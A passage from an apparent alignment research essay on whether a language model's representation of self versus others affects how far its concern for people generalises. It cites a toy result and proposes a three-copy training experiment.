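These agents show that a system can model self and other separately and still give weight to the other's welfare. But Albarracin and colleagues set λ by hand, so the result follows largely from the design. A language model's values come instead from training on a limited set of examples, and how far they extend beyond those examples may depend on how the model represents people. In the toy case with a penalty, two learners with the same rewards ended up with concern for others that was 29% and 7% as strong as their concern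 for themselves. The difference arose only because their owner tags had different lengths.

So separation doesn't matter where training directly rewards or penalises how a model treats someone, but it may matter in situations that training doesn't cover. Researchers could test this by training three copies of a model with the same examples and rewards for treating people well. One copy's training would include an extra term that brings its representations of self and other closer together. Another's would include an equally strong term that brings together its representations of two strangers, in case any such disruption changes behaviour. The third would have no extra term. If only the copy with more self-other overlap gave up more to help people in new situations, such as when Bob needs a warning about the rotten floor, then the way a model represents self and other would matter in those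 situations.
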